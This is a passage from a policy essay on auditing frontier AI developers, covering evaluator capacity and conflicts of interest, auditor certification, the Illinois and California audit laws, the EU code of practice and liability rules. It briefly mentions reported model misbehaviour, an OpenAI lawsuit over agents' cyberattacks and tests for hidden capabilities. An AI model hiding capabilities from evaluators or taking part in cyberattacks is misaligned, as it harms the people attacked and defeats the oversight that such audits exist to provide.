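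If the best-funded government institute got this wrong, smaller evaluators probably will too. Having each one build its own secure laboratory would be wasteful. AISI has published tools for isolating models during tests, along with parts of its engineering handbook, but these still need skilled people to run them. Governments could instead pay for a few secure facilities for approved evaluators to share, as physicists share a particle accelerator.

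AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR is one of the few groups with the skills to do this, but AISI is one of its donors. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that arises when auditees pay their auditors, and it shows how few qualified reviewers in such a small field have no ties to the organization under review.

### Power and trust

In May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the European Commission still had no hands-on access to Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at cyberattacks. AISI had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. This looks like good evidence that an institute relying on voluntary access learns more than a regulator.

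Developers may have preferred AISI to the Commission because AISI couldn't fine them, or simply because it was better prepared. The Commission's powers hadn't yet begun, which weakens the first explanation. AISI also had more technical staff, nearly three years of experience and close ties to British intelligence. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a different model that month, a spokesperson couldn't say which officials would receive it and gave no details of how they would keep it secure.

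The threat of punishment probably still makes companies more guarded. A developer that gives a regulator detailed logs of its model's misbehaviour may be supplying the evidence for a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early and may now face investigations over them, and their lawyers will consider that before the next disclosure. The Commission could reduce the problem by promising smaller penalties for companies that disclose an incident promptly and much larger ones for those that hide it.

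A voluntary institute learns only about companies that are willing to talk. More than 30 companies stayed out of the AI Office's informal discussions until it sent them formal requests, and an institute without legal powers would probably have learned very little from them. Companies can also become less willing over time. AISI has kept its access despite some unwelcome findings, but it has never had to tell a developer that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

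So far AISI has almost certainly learned more than the AI Office about how frontier models behave. The AI Office is in a better position to find out what a reluctant company is doing, though it hasn't yet shown that it can. A government that can fund only one should probably hire testers first, because a regulator without them can't tell whether a company's answers are true.

With more money, a government could keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies. Developers would share models and logs with a testing institute, and the regulator would step in if they refused. If the testers report every violation they find, developers will treat them as inspectors, but if they report none, the government may know about a serious danger and do nothing. One compromise is to keep ordinary test results confidential but require the institute to report immediate dangers and signs of deliberate concealment.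 Developers would have to know this rule before they agreed to a test.

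## Recruiting and training auditors

Testing institutes, regulators and private auditors recruit from the same small group of specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. More than 100 of them work at AISI, which is unlikely to lend many to audit firms.

METR has told donors that its work is limited mainly by its ability to grow its team. It competes with AI developers for staff, so when those companies raise salaries, auditing them becomes more expensive.

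### How many people the audits would need

If ten developers each need a team of 20 auditors for six months a year, the audits would take 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 person-years each year. If there are 300 specialists and 80% have other work they can't drop, the remaining 60 could supply 60 person-years, 40 fewer than the audits need.

Apart from the "few hundred" specialists, these numbers are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on team size. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. With teams of six, the same ten audits would need only 30 person-years, and there would nominally be enough specialists.

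Timing could make the shortage worse. If all ten audits began in January, they would need 200 people at once, while staggering them could halve that number. Teams also need particular skills. If each needs two biologists, ten simultaneous audits need 20, and extra security engineers can't fill those roles. The field also has to replace people who leave. If a quarter of a 100-person workforce quits each year, it has to recruit 25 people a year to stay the same size.

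At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, including overheads, each audit in the example would cost $2.5 million. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost $1 million or more, and at the same rate $1 million would pay for a team of only eight people for six months.

### What auditors need to know

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 people about making a profession of AI assurance, which includes audits, red-teaming and impact assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology ran the interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees came from audit firms, evaluators, standards bodies and organisations that train or certify people, and included METR's head of policy.

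They broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and risk management experience. Hardly anyone has deep expertise in all three, so they preferred teams of specialists to individuals who know a little of everything. But even an excellent lawyer and an excellent engineer can fail to turn a legal duty into a test. Groves and colleagues therefore treat explaining one's work to people in other fields as a required skill for auditors.

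The interviewees disagreed about what the job involves. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined process, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever service they sold. Many had worked on simpler systems, such as hiring software, which have fairly well-established tests. One said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is right, someone trained to test chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

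Britain's AI assurance industry may be less help than its size suggests. More than 500 companies there offer assurance products or services, and about 80 specialise in them, but few are likely to have staff who could test a frontier model for biological risks.

Fifteen interviews can't show which kind of training produces better auditors. Several interviewees also had a conflict of interest. When the researchers asked who should set standards or certify auditors, many suggested their own organisation.

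### Training public officials

European regulators have tried training on a larger scale. From December 2023 to December 2025, UNESCO worked with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) to prepare officials to enforce the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 countries attended training in person. Eight specialised modules drew more than 200 registrations. The project also produced three case studies, a training toolkit and a board game about supervising AI.

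Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs, and all said the case studies improved their understanding. These answers are encouraging, though people often enjoy a course without learning to do the job. A better test would be to give officials a flawed evaluation before and after the training and count how many of the flaws they find, but the European Commission reports no test of this kind.

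The case studies cover an algorithm that decides unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public services, and the labelling of AI-generated content. They suit national authorities that supervise products built on frontier models, but they don't teach auditors how to look for hidden capabilities. UNESCO came closer to teaching this at a later expert meeting, which included hands-on exercises in evaluation, red-teaming and cybersecurity. Exercises can introduce these skills, but auditors probably need months of practice on real models to become good at them.

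In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute suggests a cheaper approach, in which a new authority starts by naming someone to lead oversight and building a library of past cases, and adds specialised monitoring units later. A similar library of failed AI audits and evaluations would help train auditors, and AISI's account of its own incident in July could be one of the first entries. Other countries can reuse much of the Dutch project's material, which is available for download from RDI's *UNESCO publicaties* (2025).

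### Where more auditors could come from

One person Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a law making annual audits compulsory from 2027, to give the field a couple of years to prepare. The December pledge allowed about four weeks, which is enough time for companies to hire existing specialists away from other work but not for anyone to train new ones.

The costs and times in the table are rough assumptions for a first budget, not measurements. A funder should replace them with real quotes.

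| Source of auditors | Assumed cost per person-year | Assumed time before useful work | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics with extra training | $100,000–$200,000 | 3–6 months | They may want a developer's jobs, grants or free access to models |
| Secondments | $150,000–$300,000, plus a replacement | 1–3 months, or longer if they need clearance | They will return to the employer that lent them |
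| Accounting and security firms | $300,000–$600,000 | Weeks for ordinary security work, 6–12 months for AI evaluation | The firm may sell the developer other services |
| Former developer staff | $400,000–$1 million | Weeks, plus any cooling-off period | They may own shares, have friends at the company or hope to return |
| AI assistance | Computing, plus people to check the results | 3–12 months to build and test the tools | The audited company or a rival may have made the model |

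**Academics** are the largest pool of technical people who don't already work in the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom could use the income. They doubt the field can quickly find enough disinterested auditors without academics. But most academics could audit only part-time. If each gave three months a year, filling the 40-person-year gap in the example would take 160 of them. Academics also build careers by publishing, while much of what an auditor learns has to stay secret. Universities could help by counting audit work towards promotion.

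**Secondments**, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, are the best way to fill a few very specialised roles. A government laboratory might lend a biologist who already has security clearance. Short loans are inefficient. If the biologist spends three months learning how to test models, a six-month secondment yields three months of useful work, while a two-year one yields 21. A developer could lend engineers to explain its systems to trainee auditors, but those engineers shouldn't judge their own employer.

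**Accounting and security firms** can supply many people. Security firms already test companies' defences, and some leading AI developers hire them for standard security audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, methods for assessing AI-specific threats, including the protection of model weights, are much less developed. Accountants know how to sample records and document their work, but they would need specialist partners for most tests of models.

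One auditor in *Going pro?* thought the logistical demands of the EU's audit rules for online platforms were so heavy that only very large firms could meet them, and said the Big Four accounting firms had largely taken over that market. A similar law for frontier AI could favour firms with large compliance departments over those that are best at finding dangerous capabilities. To avoid this, regulators could let a large firm and a small evaluator qualify together, with the large firm handling the records and the evaluator testing the models. The large firm should also have to stop selling consulting to the developer, to avoid a conflict of interest like Andersen's at Enron.

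Former developer staff need the least training. They know which logs exist, which shortcuts engineers take and which questions a company would prefer to avoid. They are also expensive to hire and have the most serious conflicts of interest.

### Shares and cooling-off periods

Many AI experts received shares from companies they might now audit. Suppose an auditor still owns $3 million of a developer's shares. A critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the auditor $150,000, which could be most of a year's pay.

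Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor not directly own shares in the audited company, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. They leave open how to treat index funds, which may hold small stakes in many AI companies.

If 20 of the 60 available specialists in the example held shares in at least one developer, banning them from all frontier audits would cut the workforce by a third. Banning them only from audits of companies whose shares they own would keep most of them at work, but an auditor with shares in Google might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Lead auditors should probably not directly own shares in any frontier developer, while specialists with a narrow technical task could work under a looser rule.

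Brundage and colleagues want people to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction, since people may be reluctant to criticise a former or future manager.

In a field that changes this quickly, a former engineer's knowledge of a company's systems may be badly out of date after a two-year wait. If a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees do specific technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead could be a front for a subcontractor who runs the audit. Requiring the lead to sign the findings might help, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing.

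Having to wait before joining a developer also makes audit jobs less attractive. An employer could pay auditors during the wait. Half pay for one year after four years of work would add 12.5% to the salary bill. That is probably worth it to avoid losing good candidates or having auditors who are looking for a job with the client. An unpaid ban would cost the employer less, but it might discourage the young technical people the field most needs.

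### AI assistance for auditors

AI could reduce the number of auditors needed. Brundage and colleagues think auditing frontier AI will probably have to rely heavily on automation, because the field must grow much faster than financial auditing did.

Suppose half of the 100 person-years in the example is spent reading documents, checking logs and rerunning tests. If AI agents cut this half by 80%, after counting the time people spend checking the agents' work, the total falls to 60 person-years. The 60 available specialists would then be just enough to complete all ten audits.

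This is an optimistic example. Agents are most useful when a person can easily check the answer, such as when they search a million log entries for people who opened a file without permission. A judgment about whether a company's safety case is convincing is harder to check. One investigator of the Hugging Face hack found that agents' analysis was often wrong, though newer models may do much better. Auditors can test this by hiding known problems in old records and comparing how many the agents and experienced people find. They should repeat the test whenever they change models.

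The best agents usually run on models from the companies that need auditing. An auditor who uses Anthropic's model to examine Anthropic depends on the client's product, while one who uses OpenAI's model may have to send Anthropic's secrets to a rival. Auditors could instead run an openly available model on their own computers or on a secure machine at the developer's office, but that model may be less capable. For important findings, it would be sensible to use models from two developers and have a person examine the cases where the results differ.

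Developers are also automating their own checks. Groves and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Meta might soon use AI for 90% of its risk assessments. If a developer and its auditor use the same model, both may miss the same problem, and the audit will seem to confirm the developer's findings independently. Groves and colleagues also ask whether AI systems that check other models should need certification, and who would provide it.

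### Certifying auditors before the methods are ready

Because recruits come from many backgrounds, clients and regulators need a way to tell who is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. Candidates would first qualify in the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). Audit firms would qualify partly by employing enough accredited people. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so a leading virologist could help test a model without first passing an exam on audit procedure.

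Almost everyone interviewed for *Going pro?* favoured some kind of certification. But a certificate only shows that someone has learned a method, so it has little value if the method is bad. New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software to compare how often it selects people from different groups. Several interviewees thought this comparison was a poor guide to the risks. Software that chose applicants almost at random could do well on it, so an auditor could follow the required method perfectly and still tell an employer very little about whether the software works.

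Some interviewees thought that even imperfect standards would help the field get started. Others worried that audits would become a formality and discredit the profession. The second concern seems stronger for frontier AI, because auditors who have built a business on an official test have a reason to resist replacing it. The public may also read too much into a certificate. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already had to be certified before going on sale.

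Some parts of an auditor's job are settled enough to certify now. An exam could cover sampling records, basic statistics, protecting confidential evidence and reporting conflicts of interest. A practical exam would be better than a written one for auditors who test models for dangerous capabilities. Candidates could look for a harmless ability planted in a model, and the pass mark could be based on how many experienced testers find it.

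Certificates for the newer skills should also expire quickly. Toxicologists on the British register have to renew every five years, but an auditor who last tested a model five years ago would know almost nothing about current ones. Annual renewal would be more reasonable, even though it would take time away from audits.

Experienced testers may not bother to get certified. One interviewee said that plenty of people "in the trenches" don't need another certification, and Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is a beginner. Certifiers could avoid this by recruiting respected testers to write and mark the practical exams and counting that work towards the testers' own certificates.

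## Laws that require or regulate AI audits

Legislators have begun to regulate AI audits before the profession has decided who is competent to do them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year but won't license the auditors. California will keep a register of auditors but doesn't yet require anyone to hire one. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to have outsiders test their riskiest models, unless they can't find anybody qualified.

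### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois added an annual audit to these requirements, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (legal summary on Mondaq, 2026).

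The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers would be exempt from the audit, just as it would escape a levy on revenue. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

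The auditor has to judge whether the developer complies with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased weights. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. But the developer chooses the danger thresholds and the precautions, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a framework that commits the developer to very little.

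The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a bioweapon, an ambitious auditor could argue that checking compliance means testing the model. A cautious one could conclude from the developer's own test results that the statement was reasonable, which is enough under the act if the developer also made it in good faith. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work under the same law, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

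Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make them read the material on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The act doesn't mention access to models or private interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants either will have to argue that the general wording covers it.

The bill defines a qualified auditor loosely. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. On a literal reading, an accounting firm that has hired a couple of such contractors would meet the experience requirement. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI. Nobody approves auditors in advance. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI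 Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that people broadly expect AI companies to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms.

Under the act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The act sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client and requires no cooling-off period for people who move between the two. It also leaves unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

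Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send that copy to state officials within 30 days of receiving the report. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general read the whole report on request, according to LegiPlex. Illinois officials have to judge the quality of an audit, but they may not see the parts of the report they need to do so.

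A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost roughly $1 million at the low end, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy a good audit. The same penalties apply to developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague frameworks.

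### California registers auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets those with proven expertise apply for official status as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. They probably include checks on whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An ordinary test of what a model can do probably isn't covered, so METR and SecureBio might not have to register for much of their current work.

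To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, its certifications, an account of its procedures and a description of itself in at most 500 words. There is no exam. The state publishes the submitted information with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor. Customers can use such a registry to find auditors, but not to judge how good they are.

The rules for registered auditors are more useful. These auditors can't audit systems that they designed or operated for the client, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for 10 years, long enough for someone to re-examine an audit after an accident. Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access, so an auditor who only read documents and never used the model would have to disclose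 that. Illinois only requires the report to describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars people from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

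The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, which has no obvious expertise in AI, investigates complaints against them. The Government Operations Agency handles complaints against all other auditors. It can refer an auditor to the attorney general or, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, remove it from the registry. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections. Since few outsiders see an audit, the most useful complaints will probably come from auditors' employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

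The agency must consider whether applicants to become IVOs can assess AI risks, have enough technical experts, manage their conflicts of interest and aren't controlled by the companies they assess. The law lets IVOs charge those companies "reasonable market rates" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to tell the state what it found at any developer.

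In a more ambitious earlier version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, a state commission would have developed a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI. The final law contains neither the commission nor the standards. Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source, got official status for verifiers, but the law does not set an agreed outcome for them to verify. The agency must now convene working groups on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

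Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq (2026).

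Compulsory audits in Illinois start a month after the California registry is due, so developers could choose their first Illinois auditors from California's IVOs, if any have qualified by then. Illinois doesn't require them to, but its attorney general would have good reason to question a developer that hired an auditor California had turned down.

### What California's experts recommended

The order also called for recommendations from a group of experts on how to strengthen the state's AI laws. The experts were Hadfield, who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*; the political scientist Rob Reich; and the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman. Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November.

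They would fill most of the gaps in the September laws. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that weren't independent or expert enough. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under Hadfield's earlier proposal, by contrast, companies choose among competing private regulators.

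At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

The experts' recommended surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors seems misguided. It would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, but if six companies each bought a $1 million audit, a 10% surcharge would raise $600,000, which wouldn't buy much computing. It would also make audits more expensive just as the state is trying to encourage them. A levy on developers' spending could raise far more without giving them a reason to choose a cheaper audit.

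Other recommendations would help auditors indirectly. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, which might cover some embedded evaluators. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

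None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so whether those bills become law depends largely on the next governor, Xavier Becerra.

### Europe's exception for missing evaluators

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers must comply with the act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply.

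Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models must have qualified independent evaluators assess those models, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

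This is a sensible way to handle a shortage, because a rule that no company can follow would teach companies to ignore rules. But a developer that wants to avoid external evaluation could offer terms no serious evaluator would accept, such as only a week of access and a developer veto over publication, and then report that it couldn't find an evaluator. The AI Office could make this harder by keeping a list of evaluators it considers qualified for each risk and asking those who declined the work why they did so.

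The code also covers less than an audit would, since its outside evaluators examine models and not whole companies.

| | Illinois | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit required? | Yes, every year for large developers | No | Outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with two exceptions |
| Against what standard? | The act and the developer's own framework | State law, with recognised industry standards where they exist | The code's rules for assessing risk |
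| Who qualifies? | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | Registered auditors. IVOs must also show expertise | Evaluators with relevant expertise, experience and good security |
| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody routinely | A state agency, or the accountancy board, after complaints | The developer, though the AI Office can question its choice |
| Who pays? | The developer | The client | Normally the developer |
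| Who reads the report? | State officials and the public, after redactions | The client | The AI Office |
| When does it start? | January 2028 | IVO criteria in May 2027, registry in December 2027, compulsory registration in January 2029 | Published in 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act is still in a House committee. Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that passage "not precise enough" and promised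 to rewrite it.

The two proposals differ most in who would screen out bad auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a licence from the Department of Commerce, which could revoke it. Anthropic's draft has no licensing, so developers, including Anthropic, would mostly decide for themselves which auditors were competent, as in Illinois. Safety advocates have called Anthropic's draft the weaker of the two.

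Federal legislation had stalled by September, and MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027. Developers may then face several audit rules at once. Illinois has planned for this by letting its officials accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, as long as the federal law requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. The voluntary White House accord wouldn't qualify. California's agency must also try to accept audits that companies have already bought for similar purposes, which could keep the small number of auditors from doing the same work twice.

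### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Supporters of voluntary audits like safe harbours because they give developers a reason to buy an audit. The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's attorney general would have designated the private organisations that issued the certificates. The law firm Pillsbury described the plan as a "certification shield", an affirmative defence that a developer could raise against certain claims.

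Giving certified developers full immunity from lawsuits would be risky. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm that would cost it $10 billion in court. Immunity would be worth about $100 million a year, a hundred times the price of a $1 million audit, so the developer would certainly want a certificate. But a certificate from a careless verifier would give the same protection as one from a strict verifier, so the developer would also have much more to gain from finding a lenient one. Victims would lose their compensation, and insurers would lose most of their reason to inspect the developer because it would have little liability left to insure.

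The final law is much more modest. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Mondaq guide suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. If a careful audit cut the developer's expected losses by a fifth, it would be worth $20 million in this example, still far more than it cost. A careless audit might be worth nothing, because the victim's lawyers could show how little the auditor had checked.

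A good audit could also hurt a developer in court. If the auditor warned that the model's weights were badly protected and the developer did nothing, people harmed by someone who later stole them would want to use the report as evidence. California's attorney general filed a lawsuit of this kind in November, suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The legal risk might lead a developer to fix the problems an audit finds, which is the purpose of an audit, or to avoid voluntary audits. A mandate like the one in Illinois removes the second option.

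Illinois also considered a bill that would have limited AI developers' liability without requiring an audit. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), introduced in February 2026, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report wouldn't have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A careless developer could therefore have avoided liability by publishing documents that nobody had checked. The act that Illinois passed instead preserves existing legal remedies but doesn't give victims a new right to sue.

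### When the auditor is at fault

Neither state sets a fine for a bad audit. The civil penalties in Illinois apply to developers. In California, an auditor can lose its registration or IVO status, and the attorney general can pursue the auditor under other applicable laws. The Illinois law adds almost nothing to the penalty that a dishonest auditor risks in the earlier model of leniency.

Victims could try to sue the auditor, but courts have often protected auditors from everyone except their clients. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally isn't liable to investors for a merely negligent audit. Courts may be less protective when people are physically hurt. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A French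 appeals court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in the breast implant case. An AI auditor that certifies a model as safe might therefore face claims that an accountant wouldn't. This is one reason for AISI and other evaluators to avoid certifying safety.

Unlimited liability would create a different problem, because a catastrophe as the Illinois act defines it could cost more than $1 billion. A lawsuit on that scale would bankrupt METR long before it compensated the victims. If nonprofits and small firms couldn't get insurance, most of the market would go to large accounting firms, which could afford the lawyers but employ few people who know how to test models.

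A cap on damages for honest mistakes, set at some multiple of the audit fee, would keep small auditors in business. The cap should not apply to auditors who knowingly sign a false report or claim to have done tests they never ran. The ten-year records that California requires would help a court tell honest mistakes from deliberate deception. For ordinary carelessness, fines after a failed back-check would be quicker than lawsuits.

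### Mandates before auditors, or auditors before mandates?

People who want a mandate before building auditing capacity argue that nobody will start an audit firm, hire biologists and build a secure testing room without some assurance that developers will pay for audits. Auditors also learn mainly by auditing, and developers have little reason to let trainees in unless a law requires it. Illinois gave the market almost 18 months' notice from the signing of its act to the first audits, compared with about four weeks under the December pledge.

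The opposing argument is that a mandate without good auditors produces meaningless certificates, which are worse than none because the public believes them. New York City's bias audits and the credit ratings of 2006 both support this argument. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required annual audits from 1 January 2026, when there were still no real frontier AI audits by Brundage and colleagues' account. The bill's supporters could reply that there were none because of the veto, and nobody can prove them wrong. But if Newsom had signed the bill, there would have been only 15 months to build an auditing profession, and developers would have had to hire auditors whether or not qualified ones existed.

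A law can create demand for audits by a certain date, but audit methods, such as tests for hidden capabilities, may not be ready by then either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people still disagree about which risks matter most.

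The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to proceed despite this uncertainty. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. Singer and colleagues favour laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safety practices but require them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. They regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Several contributors to the paper have since joined organisations with a stake in such laws, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office.

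Singer and colleagues also argue that California's early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks must be, will shape its approach for years. The level of detail is especially important for auditors. A junior auditor with the access logs can check a developer's promise that no more than 20 named people can copy the model weights, but even an excellent auditor can't find a violation if the developer promises only "appropriate" protection. Regulators could therefore increase auditing capacity quite cheaply by insisting on testable promises.

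The disagreement over sequence is partly about how deep the audits need to be. Based on the earlier staffing estimates, the field could probably carry out the Illinois audits with small teams, but not AAL-3 audits of the same companies. A legislature could reasonably require limited audits now and set a later date for deeper ones. An independent body could delay that date if too few auditors had passed a practical test. If developers made that decision instead, they would have an incentive to keep auditors from becoming ready.

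The early audits will be shallow, so their reports need to make that obvious. Illinois could copy California's rule that auditors list what they didn't check. It could also require them to state the assurance level plainly, so that readers don't mistake a review of paperwork for a test of the model.

Developers and auditors can run trial audits before January 2028. The legal summary of the Illinois act suggests that developers consider one to find problems while there is still time to fix them. Philanthropists could pay for the trials on condition that the auditors publish their methods and the obstacles they met. Ten trials at AAL-1 prices would cost $3 million to $6 million, and the Illinois attorney general could compare the results with the first compulsory reports.

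## Lessons from building institutions in weak states

Illinois and California have written rules for AI auditing, a profession that hardly exists yet. Governments of poor countries have often done something similar, usually with a donor's encouragement. Many of the agencies they set up never did their jobs, others worked well for a few years, and a handful have lasted for decades.

### Agencies that only look right

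*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) attributes many of the failures to isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. Uganda's anti-corruption laws, for example, once scored 99 out of 100 in a rating that also found an enormous gap between the country's laws and its practice. In 2013, newspapers in Kampala reported that Britain had cancelled a large loan because of corruption.

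Institutions benefit from mimicry when nobody measures their results. A restaurant with bad food loses its customers, but a ministry gets its budget whether or not it does its job well, so outsiders tend to judge it by its laws, manuals and training courses. After a civil conflict in Solomon Islands, donors helped pay for an impressive new courthouse with a low carbon footprint, but people seldom use it. A police station two blocks away has a backlog of hundreds of cases, most of which don't need a courthouse.

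By analogy, a state could have an AI audit law, a registry and signed reports and still not know whether developers' claims are true. It would be more useful to count how often back-checks contradict the auditor and how often a developer changes something because of an audit, since the number of audits wouldn't reveal the problem.

Andrews and colleagues also warn against "premature load bearing", or giving an agency more work than it can handle. An engineer bridging a chasm might first shoot an arrow across with a thread attached, then use the thread to pull across a string, then a rope, and finally a steel cable. A heavy load sent across on the string would break it and fall. Donors expected Afghanistan to build a full range of modern institutions when its government had about $10 a year of its own revenue to spend on each citizen, compared with $17,554 in the United States.

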